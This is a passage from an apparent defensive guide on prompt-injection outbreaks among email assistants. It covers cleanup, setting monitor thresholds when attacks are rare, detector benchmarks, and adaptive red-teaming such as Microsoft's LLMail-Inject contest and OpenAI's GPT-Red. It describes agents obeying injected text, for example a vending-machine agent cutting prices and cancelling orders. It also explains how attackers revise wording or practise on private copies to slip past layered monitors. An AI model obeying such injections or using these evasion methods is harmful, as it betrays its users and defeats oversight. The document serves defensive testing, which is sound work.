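4. **Find every carrier.** The company can search for the shared passage, for links and files that travelled with it, and for anything with a taint label from the original email. The search should include sent mail, drafts, attachments, memory notes, scheduled tasks and backups. It should also run backwards from the first known case, which may not be where the outbreak began.
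5. **Clean memory and indexes.** The company has to delete or repair the hostile entries and any summaries based on them, then rebuild the indexes from clean documents.
6. **Warn recipients.** Outside recipients need to know which message to delete and that their assistants may have stored it. The warning shouldn't quote the hostile text, because the recipients' assistants may read the warning too. The sender, time and subject are enough to find the message.
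7. **Restore.** The company can turn sending back on for a few agents at first, with a rule that blocks the known passage, and keep watching for it.

For step 4, *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks whether an instruction in memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every affected memory from the main attack and 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. That false-alarm rate could be annoying in daily use but is acceptable in a clean-up, when a person can review each flagged memory before deleting it.

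PropGuard can do step 5 without discarding all the affected work. It looks for harmful events that have no harmful event before them, corrects the message, memory or tool result responsible, then reruns the later steps that depended on it. In tests of tool attacks, the group as a whole resisted the attack in 97% of tasks with this method, compared with 87% when PropGuard only cut out the suspicious steps. A company could redo a summary or a memory note this way, but not an email that Bob has already read.

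### Why deleting the original email is not enough

By the time Bob's assistant has stored Alice's reply, the line about tulips may be in six places: Alice's inbox, her sent mail, her index entries for both emails, Bob's inbox and Bob's index. Deleting the club's email from Alice's inbox removes only one copy. Alice's assistant can still retrieve the line from her index or sent mail, and Bob's assistant can pass it on from Bob's own copies.

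Blocking the club's address wouldn't help either, because the later copies come from colleagues. Zhou and colleagues compared a defence that dealt only with the original attackers with one that also dealt with the agents they had affected. When the defence left the affected agents alone, the attack success rate after three rounds was higher by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks.

Copies can also go unused for a long time. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one chain of infections stopped for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because the hostile files were still circulating. A few days without new infections after a clean-up are therefore weak evidence that the outbreak is over. The company should keep searching for the passage for at least as long as its assistants can retrieve old mail, and check any backup before restoring it.

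## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, almost every alarm will be false, even if the monitor does very well in tests. That makes it hard for people to take an alarm seriously, which is the first step in containing an outbreak.

### One hostile email in 10,000

Suppose the assistants at Alice's company write 10,000 emails a day, and one of them carries hostile text. The company checks each email with a monitor that performs as well as the Virtual Donkey did with all three measures of overlap, so its detection rate is 1.0 and its false-positive rate is 0.015. The monitor flags the hostile email and about 150 of the other 9,999. Only about one in 151 flagged emails is hostile, which is a precision of about 0.7%. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about five hours a day.

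In general,

precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of emails that are hostile (the prevalence), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Precision is high only when f is well below π. In this example f is 150 times as large as π.

The same monitor gives very different results as the prevalence changes:

| Hostile emails in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
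|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 75 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 149 | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 150 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 0.7% |

The top row assumes that half the drafts are hostile, as in the test set that Cohen and colleagues used. Someone who judged the monitor by its precision in that row would expect nearly every alarm to be real.

The monitor's scores can overstate the probability of an attack when attacks are rare. A classifier trained on a set in which half the drafts are hostile may give a new draft a 99% probability of being hostile. If only one draft in 10,000 is hostile in actual use, the true probability is about 1%, even if the score was accurate for the training mix.

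Precision improves during an outbreak. If 100 emails a day carried hostile text, daily alarms would rise from about 151 to 249. The company could notice that increase before anyone had reviewed an alarm.

### Adding a second check

The company can pass the 151 flagged emails to a second check, such as a language model acting as a judge. Suppose the judge keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

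| | Hostile emails flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap check alone | 1 | 150 | 0.7% |
| Overlap check, then judge | 0.95 | 7.5 | 11% |

Over 20 days, staff would review about 150 false alarms instead of 3,000, and the company would miss one hostile email in 20. The judge can be fairly slow and expensive because it processes only 151 emails a day.

This calculation holds only if the two checks err independently, so that the judge wrongly flags just 5% of the harmless emails that the overlap check has already flagged. The judge's error rate may be higher on those emails, because many will be forwards or replies that quote instructions. It might keep 60% of the false alarms, leaving 90 a day and a precision of about 1%. In the worst case it would keep all 150, since a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless mail would flag 500 emails a day if it read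 every one, and those 500 could include all 150.

The detection rate falls to 95% in this example whether or not the errors are independent, because the overlap check misses nothing. If the overlap check also caught only 95%, the combined rate would be about 90% with independent errors, and 95% if both checks missed the same emails.

Checks that use different evidence are more likely to err independently, so the overlap check might work well with one that looks at recipients. Instead of assuming independence, the company can run the judge on a few hundred of the overlap check's false alarms from its own mail and count how many the judge also flags.

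### Starting from an alarm budget

A company can't easily choose a threshold by deciding what precision it wants, because it doesn't know how many hostile emails its assistants write. It does know how many alarms its staff can review. Since nearly all alarms are false when attacks are rare, that number practically determines the false-positive rate. With time for 20 alarms a day, the company could proceed as follows:

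1. Divide the budget by the traffic. Twenty alarms in 10,000 emails allow a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
2. Run the monitor on a large sample of recent emails, including forwards, templates and long threads.
3. Set the threshold so that 0.2% of the sample scores above it.
4. Measure the detection rate at that threshold, using hostile emails that played no part in training the monitor or setting the threshold.
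5. Count the alarms each week, and repeat the process if the number drifts.

If the detection rate in step 4 is too low, the company needs a better monitor, more reviewers or a second check. With the judge from the earlier example, the overlap check could flag 400 harmless emails a day and still leave only 20 for people to review. That would let the company lower the overlap check's threshold and catch more hostile text.

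Step 3 requires a large sample of emails. In a sample of 1,000, only two would score above the threshold, so where the threshold falls would depend largely on chance. In two days' traffic, about 40 would score above it. A few unnoticed hostile emails in a sample of that size would hardly affect the threshold.

### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested detectors this way in *PromptShield*. Their detector, also called PromptShield, is not Microsoft's Prompt Shields. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 other texts, a mix of harmless chat requests, harmless tasks and tasks with injections. They set a threshold for each of four false-positive rates. The last two columns below apply their results to the company with one hostile email in 10,000.

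| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 50 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 10 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 5 | 8.7% |

Reducing the false alarms from 100 a day to 5 halves the detection rate, and more than nine alarms in ten are still false.

This detector's high AUC of 0.998 doesn't show how well it would work for a company that can tolerate only ten false alarms in 10,000 emails. That company needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. The AUC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range the company can use is only a thousandth of what is averaged. A detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.999.

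AUC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Among the older detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, Meta's PromptGuard had the highest AUC, at 0.874, but it caught only 12.8% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. InjecGuard caught 20.4% at the same rate, with an AUC of 0.765. Increasing PromptShield's training data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised its AUC only from 0.981 to 0.998, but it raised the detection rate at 0.1% false positives from 28% to 65%.

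A detector's default threshold is unlikely to suit the company either. At the usual threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring this down to about 1%. Meta reported that PromptGuard detected 71% of attacks at that false-positive rate on Meta's own test data, more than five times the share Jacob and colleagues measured.

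Small detectors did much worse at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 1%, a version of PromptShield with 184 million parameters caught 43% of injections, while the version with 8 billion parameters caught 95%.

PromptShield's results probably won't carry over exactly to email. The test texts were in English and included no tool calls, and most of the attacks followed published templates. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. The result at a 0.05% false-alarm rate is especially uncertain because that rate means at most 12 false alarms among the 24,000 texts.

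### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some harmless emails set off far more false alarms than others. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They found trigger words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results. The set has 339 texts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

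Four openly available detectors, including PromptGuard and version 2 of ProtectAI's classifier, each flagged more than 40% of these texts. For example, ProtectAI's classifier flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. Similar language is common in office email, where people often ask each other to ignore an earlier message or cancel a meeting.

Li and Liu reduced the problem in their own detector, InjecGuard, by testing it on each token in its vocabulary separately and then retraining it. A single token can't be an attack, so each one that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They added 1,000 harmless texts generated from the flagged tokens to the training data. InjecGuard then averaged more than 83% accuracy across hostile texts, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject. But in Jacob and colleagues' tests, it caught only a fifth of injections at a false-positive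 rate of 1%, so reducing this bias doesn't by itself make a detector usable when attacks are rare.

Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested models built to filter unsafe content in general:

| Model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

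IBM's Granite did worst, with its false positive rate rising from 1.8% for one trigger word to 10.6% for three. These results don't measure detection, so a filter that never flagged anything would score perfectly. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 and LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks.

Long texts also cause false alarms. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long harmless texts for three detectors, including Microsoft's TaskTracker, and a low rate for its own detector on the same texts.

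### What 1,500 test emails can prove

The Virtual Donkey missed none of about 1,500 hostile test drafts. If its true miss rate is m and the drafts are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n drafts is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With n = 1,500, this gives 0.2%, so one could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one hostile draft in 500.

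That bound applies only if the test drafts are independent samples of the attacks the company will face. Cohen and colleagues made all 1,500 drafts by placing the same worm prompt among different employees' emails. The result is good evidence that the monitor recognises this prompt in many mailboxes, but the drafts are closer to a single sample when used to judge how it handles other prompts. A monitor that caught all 20 of 20 unrelated attack texts could still miss up to 14% of such texts.

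The false-positive rate of 0.015 comes from a threshold adjusted to catch every hostile draft in the test, so having no misses at that setting was guaranteed. The detector also missed none at the default threshold, which is fairer evidence, but that setting would give the company about 280 false alarms a day instead of 150.

The false-positive rate is uncertain too. A rate of 0.015 means about 22 false alarms among 1,500 harmless drafts. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 2.2%, so the company might see between 100 and 220 false alarms a day. A test would need about 3,000 independent harmless emails with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

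A company can't learn its monitor's miss rate just by using it, because nobody reviews the emails that the monitor lets through. Checking a random sample of them would hardly help. If one email in 10,000 was hostile and the monitor missed 5% of those, reviewers would find about one miss in every 200,000 emails they checked. The company would learn more by planting test injections of many different kinds.

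### How common injections are in real traffic

No published study seems to give the share of company email that contains prompt injections. The nearest figures come from public sites and vary enormously.

Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 injections among 19,802 posts (2.6%) on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Riegler and Gautam collected the posts from 28 to 31 January 2026, when the site had just opened. One account wrote 60 of the injections, nearly all identical. Riegler and Gautam don't explain how they identified the injections.

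Other definitions give very different rates for the same site. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of the same archive for patterns typical of attacks. They found 15,915 attacks in about 483,000 posts and comments, but classed only 3.7% of the attacks as prompt injection, or about 0.1% of all content. They classed most of the others as API injection. Riegler and Gautam's main example of a prompt injection also contains commands for the site's API, so the two studies may have put similar posts in different categories. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) used keywords that also covered embedded marketing, and flagged 10% of items on Moltbook but 0.5% on another agent platform. That paper is weaker evidence because one of its other rates doesn't match its own counts.

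None of these rates applies to company mail. Anyone with an agent can post on Moltbook, and agents are the intended readers, so the site is an obvious place to try an injection. Most company mail comes from colleagues and known contacts, and spam filters remove some of the rest. The monitor in the example also checks emails that assistants write. Such an email is hostile only if an injection arrived, the assistant read it and the model copied it into the email.

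Prevalence depends heavily on what senders have to gain. Job applicants have a reason to influence an AI screener, and *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, about 1%, using a detector with a precision of 86%. At a prevalence of 1%, a monitor with the error rates from the earlier example would have a precision of 40%, so a company could reasonably set a lower threshold for its recruitment mailbox than for its other mail.

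Injections are much rarer on the web as a whole. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, or about one page in 124,000. Most false matches were harmless uses such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Because injections were so rare, more than half of the matched pages were harmless, even though the search wrongly matched only about one harmless page in 110,000.

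Evidence from email itself is limited. Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts to influence AI assistants through links in emails over 60 days, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of emails. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, write that they rarely see the kind of injections that make headlines. They put the figure at "less than 1%" without saying of what. More often, they see attackers hide harmless text, such as an old newsletter or part of a romance novel, to make a phishing email look innocent to an AI filter.

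The number of alarms a monitor raises isn't a reliable estimate of prevalence. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule to find instructions hidden in email with invisible characters. At first it kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers' test messages. On 9 February 2026, matches rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million because a phishing campaign put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get past filters. The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI. The alarms were still useful because the emails were hostile, but a team with a fixed budget for reviewing prompt injections would have received far more alarms than it could review.

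### Flagging, holding and blocking

The right threshold also depends on what the monitor does when it raises an alarm. Let p be the probability that a flagged email is hostile, L the loss if a hostile email goes out, and c the cost of acting on a harmless one. If the action prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

p > c ÷ (c + L)

The costs in this table are invented, with L set at $5,000.

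| Action | Effect on a harmless email | Cost per false alarm | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The user reads a warning and sends the email | $1 | 0.02% |
| Hold | The email waits for a reviewer | $5 | 0.1% |
| Block | The email never arrives, and work may be lost | $100 | 2% |

The overlap check's precision of 0.7% justifies holding emails but not blocking them. Adding the judge raises precision to 11%, which justifies blocking. These precision figures are averages, so a company could also block the emails with the highest scores and hold the others.

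Flagging looks best in the table only because the formula assumes that users heed the warning. If they heed one warning in five, p has to be five times as high, about 0.1%. Users who have seen 150 false warnings for every real one will probably heed even fewer.

Holding suspicious messages works only if someone reviews them. Since July 2026, Defender for Office 365 has quarantined incoming emails it identifies as prompt injections, according to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026). The feature is on by default for eligible customers, and administrators can report false positives and allow exceptions. O365Reports notes that quarantined messages are normally deleted after 15 days. A harmless email that nobody reviews in that time is lost, just as if Defender had blocked it.

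In the example with 10,000 emails a day, the company could hold all 151 flagged emails for the second or two that the judge takes, release the roughly 142 that the judge clears, and have a person review the other eight or nine.

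## Testing the monitor against attackers who adapt

Setting the threshold on ordinary mail controls the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show how much hostile mail gets through once attackers rewrite their messages to evade the monitor. To measure that, a company has to test the monitor against attackers who adapt.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, often against a different system. If one fails, the test moves on to the next, whereas a real attacker would change the message and try again.

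*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing attacks with attacks developed for a specific model. In AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

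Detectors can also fail when attackers adapt to them. *Seven Cross-Domain Techniques for Prompt Injection Detection* (2026), a revised version of *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a preliminary test of one of its own detectors. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 once the attacker took its design into account. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past eight published defences more than half the time.

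### A test procedure

If Alice's company tests the monitor on its assistants' mail, it should use an isolated copy of the system, with test accounts and a harmless payload such as the line about tulips, so that a successful attack can't spread to real mailboxes.

1. Choose a false-positive rate, set the threshold on harmless mail to match it, and freeze the monitor. This includes its model and instructions as well as its threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors, likewise fixes every threshold before testing.
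2. Write down what the attackers know, what they see after each attempt, what they may change and how many attempts they get.
3. Define success. An attempt succeeds only if the text gets past the monitor, Alice's assistant passes it on, and Bob's assistant obeys it or sends it further. The company should record how far each attempt gets.
4. Let the attackers develop their attacks on some of the mailboxes, then test the best ones on mailboxes they haven't used.
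5. Measure the false-positive rate again on fresh harmless mail, because a monitor that blocked everything would do perfectly in step 4.
6. Report the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of attackers who succeeded at least once.

If the company improves the monitor afterwards, it needs new attacks for the next round. The old ones have become a fixed test set.

Studies differ greatly on step 2:

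| Test | What the attacker sees after an attempt |
|---|---|
| *PIDS-Bench* | Nothing, since the attacks don't change |
| *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* | Whether the agent's model obeyed, but not the detector's score |
| *LLMail-Inject* | Whether the email reached the model, got past the detector and caused the right action |
| GPT-Red | Sometimes everything the model did, and often the probabilities of its words |

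*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's activations, using 2,000 attacks per model. The researchers revised some of these attacks until the model obeyed them, but they didn't revise any to fool the detectors. The results therefore don't show how well the detectors would resist an attacker who knew their verdicts.

A stranger who emails Alice usually won't learn whether the monitor flagged the message. But the stranger may be able to buy the same product, or download the same classifier, and practise on it. The company should therefore run the test twice, once giving the attacker no feedback and once showing the attacker the monitor's verdict after every attempt.

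### Success per attempt and per attacker

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that stops 99% of attempts will still miss at least one from most attackers who persist. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

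Large competitions show a similar gap. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 1.8 million injection attempts, of which a little over 60,000 (about 3%) made an agent break its rules. Attacks in a benchmark built from those data then succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants succeeded against every model at least once.

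Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The table compares the formula's predictions with results from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

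| Model | Success at first attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than independent attempts would produce, probably because almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeds within a few tries. CAISI saw the same pattern when it tried each of five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

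An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an attacking model did better by repeatedly revising one attack than by making the same number of unrelated attempts. A company should therefore measure the attacker's success rate over a stated number of attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate of the first attempt.

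### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* describes an unusually detailed test of email defences against attackers who adapt. Microsoft ran the contest in two rounds, from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different emails.

Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant running on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user asked the assistant a fixed question, and the assistant answered it using the attacker's email and several harmless ones. The attack succeeded if the email made the assistant send a specific message to a specific address without the user requesting it.

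The contest had four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker's email also had to be among the ten that the search retrieved. The fourth level required the assistant to leak a profit forecast from another email.

The attackers faced Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, a language model acting as judge, or all of these together. The contest organisers set the detectors' thresholds to keep false positives below 5% on their test emails. The attackers knew how the defences worked but not the system prompt or the exact name of the mail tool. They couldn't read the assistant's answer, but the organisers told them which stages their email had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

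#### How far the submissions got

In the first round, about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions reached the model's input. The organisers also recorded what the model did with emails that a detector had flagged, which gives these approximate counts:

| Stage | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions at this point | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| The assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
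| It also used the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| It also wrote the right message | 3,000 | 21,400 |

In *LLMail-Inject*, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely. The assistant called the mail tool for 19% of flagged emails but only 4% of unflagged ones. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between getting past a detector and controlling the model. That is plausible, but participants also sent some harmless emails to test the defences, which would lower the 4% figure.

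About 24,400 submissions produced exactly the action the attacker wanted, and the detectors flagged 88% of them. The detectors' true rate was higher, because the total includes submissions to levels that used only Spotlighting and had no detector to flag them.

#### Results by defence

The organisers also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. After the contest, they reran the detectors on 25,323 first-round attacks that had triggered the mail tool.

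| Defence | Teams that succeeded, level 4 with GPT-4o-mini | Average attempts before a team's first success | Detection rate on the saved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | Not given | 99.8% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the saved attacks, but almost a third of the teams that attacked it on this level got through. Participants had written many of the saved attacks to beat other defences. A team attacking the judge could keep revising its attack until the judge missed it.

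The attempt counts cover all four levels and leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort required. They also varied widely between teams. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948 attempts, nearly twice the average.

#### The second round

For the second round, the organisers updated Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, and blocked paraphrases of attacks that had succeeded in the first round. They also added warnings to the assistant's system prompt and removed special characters from the emails. Nobody beat all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, but three teams on the leaderboard did when it ran on Phi-3, so the perfect result depended on the model as well as the defences.

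*LLMail-Inject* reports that the organisers changed too many things at once to tell which changes helped. The second round was also shorter, had fewer participants and used only the two simpler kinds of request. The attackers had improved too. The original version of Prompt Shields detected 60.4% of the saved attacks from the first round but only 42.5% of those from the second.

The contest ended when the assistant sent its message. To start an outbreak, an attacker would also need that message to contain the attack and a second assistant to read it, so success would probably be rarer.

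### GPT-Red as an automated attacker

People are slow and expensive testers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to do similar work by *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe the process:

1. The software picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. It also picks a place where outside text enters the task, such as the body of an email.
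2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises it. It can repeat this several times before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The defender runs again with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task.
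6. Training adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Early versions trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many defenders produced more variety, which helps when testing a monitor because an attacker that uses only a few kinds of attack could miss the monitor's weaknesses.

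#### Comparison with human testers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this advantage may come from practising on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

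GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers through Slack. It practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can build a good copy of a company's assistant could likewise develop most of an attack before sending the company anything.

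#### The sixfold improvement

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark it fails one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, the hostile text comes from the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. Neither figure applies to hostile email, which is an indirect injection.

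OpenAI's results for indirect injections are also good but less dramatic. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the human attacks saved from the competition, but those attacks were fixed. On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had held out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

Anthropic's comparison is an outside check, though from a competitor. Schneier on Security reports that attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, almost no improvement on the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict the sixfold claim, which concerns direct injections and a different earlier model, but it is more relevant to an assistant that reads mail.

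### A model's resistance is not a detection rate

GPT-Red's results measure how often attacks on a model succeed, not how often a monitor detects them. Wallace and colleagues ran the competition scenarios without the other safeguards around OpenAI's products, which they note makes attacks succeed more often than they would in practice.

It can be hard to tell from the overall attack success rate whether the monitor or the agent stopped most attacks. If 1% of attacks succeed, the monitor may have missed 2% of them and the agent followed half of those, or the monitor may have missed half and the agent followed 2%. A monitor that misses half would offer little protection if the company switched to a weaker model. A company should therefore run the same attacks with the monitor off, with it on, and with it on in front of a model that is more likely to follow malicious instructions.

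An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the model it targets. When LLMail-Inject's organisers reran saved attacks unchanged on newer models, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks, of which 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. These attacks weren't revised after failures, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

Most public adaptive tests from 2026 focus on agents, but *BrowseSafe++* (2026) also covers defences. It first tries an injection as written, then has a model revise it using the agent's response, varying the strategy so that the revisions differ. The same method would suit testing an email monitor if success also required the text to affect a second agent. OpenAI produced self-copying injections by adding a similar goal to an automated attacker.

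OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, but a company could let an ordinary model test its attacks and revise them. The company should use several attackers, including people, and try attacks that have beaten other systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks able to beat the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true.

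### Do more layers help?

Developers of defences often argue that no single layer needs to be perfect, because each one makes an attack harder. LLMail-Inject gives this some support. Teams needed far more attempts to beat the judge than to beat Prompt Shields, and only 17% beat all the defences together on level 4 with GPT-4o-mini.

But adding layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, as the saved attacks from the first round show:

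| Detectors | Missed by all, if errors were independent | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Prompt Shields and the judge | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Prompt Shields and TaskTracker examine different evidence, and their errors were nearly independent. The two versions of TaskTracker use the same method on different models, and both missed the same attack more than twice as often as independent errors would predict. About 50 attacks got past all four detectors, compared with the two expected if their errors were independent.

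An adaptive attacker will look for wording that gets past every layer at once. Many successful submissions read like ordinary work email, which could fool any detector that judges the text. Limiting what the agent may do after reading outside mail should add more protection than another text detector would, because the limit fails for different reasons than the detectors do.

Adding layers also increases false alarms. The combined defences flagged 10% of the harmless Enron emails, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day at Alice's company. Thresholds strict enough to avoid this would make the combined defences catch fewer attacks.

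An automated attacker can make 506 attempts with little effort if nothing happens when it fails. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic for an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6 and operated a graphical interface. Attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards, and still succeeded 57.1% of the time with them.

Layers are more valuable if an alarm stops the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of raising an alarm, and the company blocks the attacker at the first alarm. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without blocking. This works only if the company can recognise the same attacker. A blocked attacker can start again from a new address, or avoid being blocked in the first place by practising on a private copy of the system,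 where the company sees no alarms.

### How to read a claim of "100% detection"

A buyer can ask the developer for the following:

- **The event.** Did the monitor detect a hostile email arriving, an agent obeying it or an agent passing it on?
- **The attacks.** How many different attacks did the test include, not counting copies?
- **The false-positive rate.** It should come from the same threshold as the detection rate, and from mail like the buyer's own.
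- **The order of events.** Did the developer freeze the monitor before seeing the test attacks?
- **The attacker.** Did anyone revise the attacks after a failure, and could they see the monitor's verdict?
- **The number of attempts.** What share of attackers succeeded at least once, and after how many attempts?
- **The chain.** Did the test continue until a second agent had read the text?
- **The model.** If the claim is really that no attack succeeded, how many succeed with the monitor switched off?
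- **The tester.** Did the developer run the test, and can anyone else repeat it on the current version?

If the developer can answer only the first two, the claim means that the monitor recognised a particular collection of attacks.
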